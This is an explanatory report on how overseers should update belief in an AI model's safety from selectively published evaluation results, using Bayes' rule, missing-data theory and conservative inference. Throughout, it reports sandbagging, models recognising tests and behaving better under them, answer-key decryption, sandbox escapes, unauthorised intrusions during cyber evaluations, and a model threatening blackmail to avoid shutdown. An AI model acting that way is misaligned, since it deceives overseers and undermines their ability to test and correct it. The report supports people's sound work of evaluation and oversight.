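# Updating belief in an AI model's safety when developers choose which evaluation results to publish

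## Safety claims, evaluation results and Bayes' rule

A safety evaluation is a defined test of one version of an AI model. Developers and outside testers run these tests to find out whether the model could do harm, whether it tends to, and whether the protections around it hold. The companies that build the largest models run many evaluations before a release and then publish a system card (also called a model card or model report), which gives some of the results and the developer's own judgement of the risk. Regulators, corporate buyers, independent researchers and ordinary users read the card and have to decide how strongly to believe that the model is safe. In this report, an overseer is anyone who must judge a model's safety without controlling which results the developer publishes.

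To apply Bayes' rule, an overseer starts with a probability that the model is safe and revises it by a definite amount for each piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is working out what the evidence is, because the company that gains most from a good result also chooses which results outsiders see.

System cards do include bad news. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5 does, and that it does worse than earlier models on requests for gory content. But the developer decides what the card covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matches or beats two earlier models on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This wording leaves open what any other evaluations found, though it is not evidence that Anthropic withheld results.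 Gray Swan (2026) says that much of the leading laboratories' internal evaluation data remains private, though the company sells safety testing and so has a stake in the complaint.

### What developers test

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and most safety evaluations belong under one of those headings.

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked to try. One Anthropic benchmark contains 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already found and published, and a model's score is the share it finds again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. This ability is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems.

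A behaviour test measures what the model does when it has a choice. For the same release, Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

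A safeguard test examines the protections around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous exchanges. Testers attack these protections with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful help past them. Before and around the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5.

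Inferring from any of these results that a model is safe requires further assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators usually test for dangerous capabilities. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, this triggers some action, such as withholding the release. If the model does badly, the developer infers that it lacks the dangerous ability. That inference holds only if the evaluators thought of all the relevant routes to harm, if nobody could cause the real harm without being able to do the proxy task, and if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to defend these assumptions when the concern is human misuse, but see no clear way to defend them when the concern is a model acting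 on its own. They conclude that nobody should use the results to argue that a system is safe without justifying the assumptions. A Bayesian overseer can be more lenient, because doubt about an assumption reduces the weight of a good result but need not reduce it to zero.

When a model does well on a test of dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks that capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after deciding that it had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines that level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing Astra therefore had to rest on its safeguards and behaviour, which made the tests of those more important.

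### What a safety claim has to name

The claim "the model is safe" is too vague for any result to support or undermine. A usable safety claim specifies a model version, a use and a threshold. For example, a hypothetical claim might be that version 3.1 of an assistant, when used by the general public with its classifiers switched on, gives seriously harmful medical advice in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations.

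The version matters because models with nearly the same name can behave very differently. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Outside testers may also see a version that the public never gets. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Published scores can also change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards.

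Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A claim about what a stranger can extract may therefore be true of Fable but false of Mythos. The choice of test prompts can also greatly change a result. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, produced disallowed sexual content about 5% of the time on a set of deliberately hard prompts. When OpenAI replayed a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the same model, the estimate was 0.07%, roughly seventy times lower. Both figures are correct, but an overseer who wants to know about everyday use needs the second, while one who worries about determined users would look first at something closer to the first.

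Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets a threshold for models that speed up the company's own AI research by a factor of two. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and adds that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a factor of two or more. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that such numbers cannot show that it did. He is right on the figures he gives, which are good evidence that the factor is below 2.5 but poor evidence that it is below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic declared in a filing for a share offering that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models. Its policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, so the verdict depended on whether one applied "observes" or "expects".

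An evaluation result is the outcome of one defined test of one model version. It is either a measured rate or a pass/fail result against a threshold. For example, a sandbox rate of 3.1% passes if the limit is 5% and fails if it is 1%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability that the overseer gives to a safety claim before seeing a result is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it takes its simplest form in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. To go back from odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The rule is:

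posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the observation looks.

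This example uses an invented model and evaluation, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The overseer's prior probability that the model is safe is 50%, where "safe" is short for a full claim that specifies the version, use and threshold. A safe model has a 95% chance of passing the evaluation, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance.

If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. The odds that it is safe rise from 1 to 1.9, and the probability rises from 50% to 1.9 / 2.9, or 65.5%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and the probability drops to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%.

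Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 200 such models, 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Of these, 95 safe models and 50 unsafe ones pass, so 95 of the 145 models that pass are safe, or 65.5%. Of the 55 that fail, only 5 are safe.

The pass changes the overseer's belief much less than the failure does because unsafe models pass so often. They might often pass a real test because of inadequate elicitation, or because of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than it does elsewhere. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*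 that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

Overseers with different priors can agree on everything about the test and still end up far apart:

| Prior that the model is safe | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 47.4% |

Further results multiply the odds again, as long as each ratio allows for what the overseer already knows.

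The possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the prior, which provides a useful check on these updates. Before the test, the overseer with the 50% prior expects a pass with probability 0.725 (the average of 0.95 and 0.50) and a failure with probability 0.275. Weighting the two posteriors by these probabilities gives 50% again. An honest test can therefore raise or lower the overseer's confidence, but the overseer can't expect beforehand that it will raise it on average. Someone whose confidence rises with every system card they read should consider whether failures are going unpublished.

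### Results that are missing

Statisticians studied missing results long before AI developers began publishing evaluations. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made some data go missing. A bathroom scale can illustrate Rubin's categories, in an example adapted from the introductory account *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. If the batteries die, the lost readings are missing by chance, or "missing completely at random". If the scale fails more often on a soft carpet than on a hard floor, and the analyst knows where each weighing took place, the readings are "missing at random", because on each type of floor the failures are unrelated to people's weight. If the scale fails more often under heavy people, the readings are "missing not at random", and the average of the remaining ones is too low.

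All three have counterparts in AI testing. A disk crash that wipes out some result files corresponds to the dead battery. The carpet corresponds to a gap in OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations for GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran the replay only on Sol, and not on the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because it was still extending the method. The reader knows which models lack a forecast, and the stated reason is unrelated to how they would have scored. Such a gap can be ignored only in the sense that it does not distort the published results. It gives no reason to distrust the figures for Sol, but it also gives no assurance about Terra and Luna, which did worse than Sol on the hard prompts about gore.

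The heavy person on the scale corresponds to a developer that publishes the evaluations its model passes and withholds the ones it fails. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from outside formal testing. Microsoft launched the assistant Bing Chat in February 2023, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues interpret this as an effort to protect the company's public image. Microsoft has not admitted that motive, but it had a clear incentive to avoid bad publicity.

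A disclosure rule is the process that determines which results the overseer sees, including who decides and on what grounds. Disclosure is selective when the chance of publication depends on the result, and a hidden failure is an unfavourable result that the developer obtained but did not publish. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer had an innocent reason for leaving out a result. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised the HealthBench scores in the GPT-6 Astra card, which measure performance on health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Correcting a faulty test is good practice, but if a developer looks for faults after every bad result and accepts every good one, the remaining results will be too favourable overall, even if every discarded result had a real fault.

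For Bayesian inference, Rubin requires a second condition besides "missing at random". The parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from the quantity of interest, which for a Bayesian means that learning about one would teach the analyst nothing about the other. Suppose careful developers publish nine results in ten and careless ones four in ten, both without looking at the scores. This meets the first condition, but if careless developers also tend to build less safe models, a system card with few results is itself evidence that the model is less safe. When both conditions hold, the reader can ignore what is missing and update on the published results alone. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which doing so always gives correct inferences. If they fail, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests finding out more about why the data are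 missing, or working through several assumptions to see how much the answer changes.

So the overseer who reads of a pass has observed more than "this result was obtained". The observation is "this result was obtained and published", and the likelihood ratio has to compare the probability of that whole event for a safe model and for an unsafe one:

P(obtained and published) = P(obtained) × P(published, given that it was obtained)

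The second factor cancels out of the ratio when publication is equally likely for safe and unsafe models that produced the same result. In the invented example, the ratio for a pass is then 1.9, as before. This holds even if the developer publishes only passes, provided that there was one test, run once, and the overseer knew of it. The selection then affects what the overseer should infer when no result is published. The ratio no longer holds if the developer could rerun the test until the model passed, or choose one pass from a large set of results whose size outsiders don't know. An unsafe model would then produce a publishable pass almost as reliably as a safe one, so a published pass should leave the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model is safe close to 50%.

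## Working out what one evaluation result is worth

Even when a developer runs a single test once and publishes the full result, the overseer still has to work out how much it should change their belief that the model is safe. The hard part is estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that an unsafe model would have produced the same result, because the published score does not include it.

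### Choosing a prior

The overseer writes down the claim first, because a prior is the probability of a particular claim. A harm rate below one in 100,000 is harder to achieve than a rate below one in 100, so for the same model, the stricter claim should have a lower prior. The overseer also gives reasons for the prior that someone else could dispute, such as how often similar claims were true of the developer's earlier models, or whether the new model's training should make the claim more or less likely to be true.

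Anthropic publishes reasoning of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 starts from "prior expectations" based on experience with earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. Its second claim is based on the alignment assessment, the company's own investigation of how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in the same order that its newer models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found.

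This order helps an outsider count each piece of evidence only once. An overseer who adopts the company's final verdict as a prior, then updates on the tests in the system card, counts those tests twice. Priors based on experience can also become more pessimistic. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

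### Updating on a measured rate

Many safety results are counts, in which k of n trials produced something harmful. The unknown is then the harm rate r, and the prior has to spread probability over every value of r from 0 to 1. Statisticians usually use a beta distribution for this, because updating it takes only addition. Its parameters, a and b, act like counts of the harmful and harmless trials that the overseer has already seen.

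prior: r ~ Beta(a, b)

posterior, after k harmful outputs in n independent trials: r ~ Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

posterior mean = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. If 300 trials produce no harmful output, the posterior is Beta(1, 301) and its mean is 1/302, or 0.33%. One harmful output would double the mean to 2/302.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a model's harm rate at about 3/n after n clean trials, without using a prior. For example, a model with harm rate r gets through 300 trials cleanly with probability (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. A clean run would be surprising at any higher rate. The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. The uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, with 95% of the posterior below 0.99%.

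The uniform prior counts heavily against very low rates of harm. It gives the claim "the rate is below one in a million" a prior probability of one in a million, and 300 clean trials raise that to only 0.03%. A developer could fairly object that the prior largely determined this result before the test began. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, sets a and b to 0.5 and halves the posterior mean to 1/602, even though neither prior contains any information about the model.

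### Why clean tests are weak evidence about rare failures

Readers can calculate the likelihood ratio without agreeing on a prior. The table uses 300 trials without a harmful output to compare a model whose harm rate is one in a million with several models that have higher rates.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it produces no harm in 300 trials | Ratio in favour of one in a million |
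|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 1.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 1.003 |

The clean run is strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. A model with the latter rate would do harm about 100 times a day if it had a million conversations a day. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the 95% upper bound to one in a million, and about 300,000 to lower it to one in 100,000, the threshold in the earlier example of a claim about medical advice.

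Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft systems needed failure rates below about one per billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. They showed that an assessor who starts with a vague prior and sees a system run without failure for some time should give only about even odds that it will run as long again. Similarly, after 300 clean trials, the uniform prior gives a probability of 301/601, barely over one half, that the next 300 will also be clean.

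They concluded that testing alone could not support claims at that level, and that any remaining confidence had to come from knowing how engineers had designed and built the system. Developers of language models can offer less of this knowledge, because nobody writes out a model's behaviour line by line.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An overseer may be able to defend one or two statements of belief but not a whole prior distribution. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The method uses whichever prior consistent with those statements leads to the least favourable conclusion.

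Bishop and colleagues (2011) worked out a simple version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model's harm rate is at most one in 100,000, and will say nothing about the other 1%. The least favourable prior assigns that 1% to a model that always does harm. The expected harm rate is then about 1%, a thousand times the expert's figure. Suppose the model then completes 300 trials without doing harm. A model that always does harm could not do this, so the least favourable prior now assigns the 1% to a harm rate of about one in 300, which is low enough that the model would pass fairly often but high enough to raise the expected rate noticeably. The expected harm rate drops to about one in 45,000. This small test was very useful because it ruled out gross failure, and the expert was already confident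 that the harm rate was very low.

The method can also show that a test adds nothing. Suppose the overseer states only a 50% probability that the harm rate is below 1%. The least favourable prior then puts half the probability just below 1% and half just above it. Models with such similar harm rates pass about equally often, so no number of clean trials moves the overseer from 50%. Clean trials help if the overseer can defend a stronger starting belief, such as a 50% probability that the rate is at most one in 10,000. In that case, 300 clean trials raise the confidence that the rate is below 1% to at least 95%, but they guarantee only 57% confidence that it is below one in 1,000.

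Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety before testing. One objection is that nobody believes the least favourable prior, and a decision based on it may reject a good model. Even so, the overseer can see from the calculation which belief supports the conclusion, and a developer who dislikes the answer knows which belief to argue for.

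### Small samples and nested tasks

These formulas assume independent trials, which real evaluations often lack. Testers who run 30 prompts ten times each have 300 trials, but if the model always reacts the same way to a given prompt, only 30 of those trials are independent and the upper bound is about 10%. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the effective number of independent trials is usually between 30 and 300. A Bayesian evaluator can give each prompt its own rate and posterior, then run more trials on the prompts whose rates are most uncertain.

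*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to larger structures. It presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The method groups repeated runs within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains such as reasoning or cybersecurity. It estimates all the levels together using partial pooling, so the estimate for each group draws partly on similar groups. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, whereas the rule of thumb for conventional statistical tests is at least 20 to 30 in each group. Small samples are common because a single agentic task, in which a model takes many steps with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars.

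The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES* describes a trial on GAIA, a benchmark of agentic tasks. The language models always solved some of the tasks and never solved others. A beta-binomial model, which allows more variation than a single fixed success rate would produce, fitted these results better than a binomial model. When the institute compared two language models, HiBayES gave similar differences to ordinary t-tests, so its benefit there was mainly a clearer account of the uncertainty.

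That account matters most near a threshold. With a limit of 25%, Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a score of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% risky. A posterior lets the overseer state the probability that the true rate is over the limit. But if a model is harmless on nineteen topics and dangerous on a twentieth with few trials, partial pooling pulls the twentieth estimate towards the harmless average, so the overseer should also ask for the raw counts.

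### Poor elicitation and tests that miss the claim

Better statistics give a better estimate of how the model did on the test, but a pass can still be weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would easily have done as well.

Poor elicitation is one reason an unsafe model might pass an evaluation. If testers use weak prompts or too few attempts, a model with a dangerous ability may not show it. Suppose this raises an unsafe model's chance of passing the hypothetical test from 50% to 80%. The likelihood ratio for a pass then drops from 1.9 to 1.19. Anthropic gives a related warning about its audits, in which investigators search for situations that bring out bad behaviour. It says that one model may fail less often than another partly because investigators didn't find the version of a situation most likely to make it misbehave.

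A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early case in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers to stay under 50%, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

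Sometimes a score measures something other than what the claim is about. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained that way is evidence of a different skill but not of skill at web research.

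The count of failures may be wrong too, because testers can only count the failures they detect. If a grader catches half of the harmful outputs, a count of zero in 300 supports an upper bound of 2%, not 1%. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems, and disclosed three incidents. A later scan of transcripts that the first had missed found a fourth incident.

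### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness makes an unsafe model more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety. In the invented test, a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 50%. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, and passes half of the others. Its chance of passing is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 1.9 to 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, so a pass raises a 50% prior to only 51.4%.

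| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Its chance of passing | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 65.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 55.9% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 51.4% | 33.3% |

Test awareness weakens passes as evidence far more than failures. If an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time, a pass raises the overseer's probability that the model is safe by 1.4 percentage points instead of 15.5, while a failure lowers it by 16.7 instead of 40.9. A failure is weaker evidence only because safe models fail this test 5% of the time by mistake, and those mistakes now make up a larger share of all failures. If the overseer can cut that rate to 0.5% by reading the transcript, a failure lowers the probability of safety to 4.8%, even at 80% recognition.

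According to Anthropic, how much a bad audit transcript should change one's view of how a model will behave in deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit. A model might misbehave in an audit because it thinks the scenario is fictional. That explanation is less reassuring for the four cyber incidents, because the systems Claude entered were real.

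More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant with a 50% prior probability of being misaligned, where a misaligned one would write vulnerable code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. They call this safety case naive because it assumes that the assistant does not adapt to being tested. Suppose that one misaligned model in a hundred recognises every test and writes safe code in it. Clean tests can rule out only the other ninety-nine, so no number of them can bring the odds below 1 in 100.

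An average score across settings can hide the difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two models. One always behaves well in settings that look like tests and badly everywhere else, while the other behaves well half the time in every setting. On an equal mixture of the two settings, their average scores are identical, so testers have to report the settings separately to tell the models apart. The paper also shows how a model can meet a safety threshold in testing but exceed it in deployment. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of evaluation runs, under a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. A finding that the model *can* do something still holds, because the testers saw it happen.

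This arithmetic depends on how much real models change their behaviour. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models harmful requests disguised with a role-play jailbreak, with and without information that an evaluation was under way. One Mistral model responded safely 3% of the time without a cue and 78% when the prompt described the evaluation in full. But the prompt named the test's theme and possible consequences, which may have worked as a hint to be careful. Recognising a test did not always make a model respond safely. When DeepSeek-R1 had records of earlier evaluations in its memory, it recognised the test 92% of the time but responded safely only 7%. Without any cue, no model in that experiment recognised more than 12% of the tests.

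Later models recognise tests more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activity in its models, which found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. They also cite an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on whether recognition affects behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated.

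Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 support the same conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic later used a scenario in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and Sonnet 4.5 never did so in the ordinary test. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, researchers then switched off internal patterns associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on those patterns. But switching them off may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested, so the result is a poor guide to how often it would blackmail anyone in real use.

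A small change in the prompt can change whether a model passes an evaluation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the effect of adding one line to a task on which models often cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. If the limit were 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail without it. The author calls the work very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, the author chose just this line, as the most informative of the prompt changes in an earlier post.

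The overseer cannot work out the likelihood ratio from recognition rates alone. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is sound, because the ratio depends on what awareness changed. The ratio for a pass would stay near 1.9 if awareness changed only the wording of the model's answers, but it would be close to 1 if an unsafe model used that awareness to hide the behaviour under test.

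Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment, and that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. It is making tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also intends to maintain arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. But Anthropic adds that models may also understand how it oversees them better than its researchers think, which could weaken monitoring too.

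## Combining several results, failures and repairs

When a developer publishes several results, the posterior odds after each one become the prior odds for the next. Suppose the developer in the invented example runs four evaluations instead of one and publishes every result. Each has the same error rates as before, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1.9 and a failure by 0.1. Suppose also that the evaluations are independent, meaning that among safe models, and separately among unsafe ones, the result of one evaluation does not help predict the result of another.

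| Results so far | Odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| One pass | 1.9 | 65.5% |
| Two passes | 3.61 | 78.3% |
| Three passes | 6.86 | 87.3% |
| Four passes | 13.03 | 92.9% |
| Three passes and one failure | 0.69 | 40.7% |

A model that passes three out of four evaluations should be judged less likely to be safe than before testing, because an unsafe model gets exactly three passes 25% of the time and a safe one only 17%. One failure cancels about 3.6 passes here (the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 1.9), but that number depends on the tests. If an unsafe model recognises 80% of them, as in the earlier example of evaluation awareness, a failure only halves the odds that the model is safe, but each pass is such weak evidence that it takes about 13 to offset one failure.

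The order of the results doesn't matter as long as the model stays the same. A failure followed by three passes also gives 40.7%.

The ratios multiply this way only when every result bears on the same claim. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, usually needs several claims to hold at once, such as that the safeguards work and that the model behaves well. In the simple form of argument that *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in the claims below it, so three claims at 90% each give 72.9% confidence in the top claim. If the claims are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

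### Evaluations that share weaknesses

Real evaluations of a model are rarely independent. Two tests may draw on the same public list of harmful prompts, or use the same grading model, which overlooks the same subtle harms in both. One team may prompt the model badly in every capability test. The tests may also all miss the same behavior, for example if they use only short conversations and the model misbehaves only in long ones. In each case, an unsafe model that has passed one test is more likely to pass the next, so the ratio for the second pass should be below 1.9.

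Exact duplicates are the extreme case. If the second evaluation always gives the same result as the first, a safe model has a 95% chance of passing both and an unsafe one a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio for passing both is still 1.9, and a hundred copies would not change it.

For cases in between, there is a rule of thumb that survey statisticians also use for people sampled in clusters:

effective number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

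Here n is the number of results and r is the correlation between any two of them among models with the same safety status. Four passes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 passes. Raising 1.9 to the power 1.6 gives odds of 2.79, or a probability of about 74%, compared with 92.9% if the passes were independent. Developers seldom publish anything that would let an outsider estimate r, so the overseer should try several values. The probability is 83% if r is 0.2 and 68% if r is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of passes stays below 2 however many the developer adds, so the probability stays below 78.3%.

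Ignoring dependence between results can lead to serious overconfidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates 32 reports that all derive from a shared source. When an aggregator treated them as independent, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 38.1% of the time. Coverage stayed near 95% when the aggregator allowed for the shared source. The researchers built the dependence into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how strongly real evaluations are correlated.

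Wrongly treating results as independent can also make a bad result look too certain. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) combines scores for two models tested on the same sample. The combined score failed the compliance test when the scores were assumed to be independent, but the result was inconclusive once their covariance was included.

### When the rule of thumb misleads

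The formula is exact for the average of equally correlated measurements. Likelihood ratios for passes and failures also depend on why the results are correlated, which cannot be expressed as a single number. The next table compares the rule with two simple models of four evaluations, both with a correlation of exactly 0.5.

| How the results depend on one another | Safe after four passes | Safe after three passes and one failure |
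|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 73.6% | 46.2% |
| Even chance that all four are copies of one test, otherwise independent | 75.8% | 40.7% |
| Each model has its own pass rate | 76.7% | 22.6% |

All three methods give nearly the same result for four passes, but their results differ when one of the four is a failure, because the rule discounts failures as heavily as passes. In the second row, the mixed result proves that the tests were not copies, so the failure should count in full. The third row is based on the assumption that pass rates vary from model to model, even among models of the same safety status. Most safe models would then pass almost everything, and a safe model would produce three passes and one failure less than 5% of the time, compared with nearly 16% for an unsafe one. An overseer can therefore use the rule for a run of passes, but should work out the effect of a failure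 separately.

The third row is a small hierarchical model. It treats the shared causes as unknowns and estimates them together with everything else, as HiBayES does for questions within domains, instead of reducing the number of results. The unknowns can include the grader's error rate and the quality of elicitation. If the grader missed a failure in one test, the passes it awarded in the others then count as weaker evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a similar purpose for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities linking them. One variable can influence many results, so the calculation doesn't count its effect several times.

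Keeping the levels separate also shows where a model is unsafe. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. It gives a 90% probability that the tested model handles at least one prompt safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a prompt would succeed on almost every attempt, however well the model handled the others on average.

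Hierarchical models need assumptions too, and an outsider may have little basis for them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative approach described earlier to this problem. It treats the assessor's doubt about independence as part of the prior and derives worst-case bounds for a system that has passed all its tests. Combining different kinds of evidence is harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a ceiling on the confidence that a clean benchmark result can support, and suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more than the combined ceiling of its evidence. But the paper gives no method for combining the ceilings, and it expresses doubt that the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative argument.

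### Penalising every failure at once

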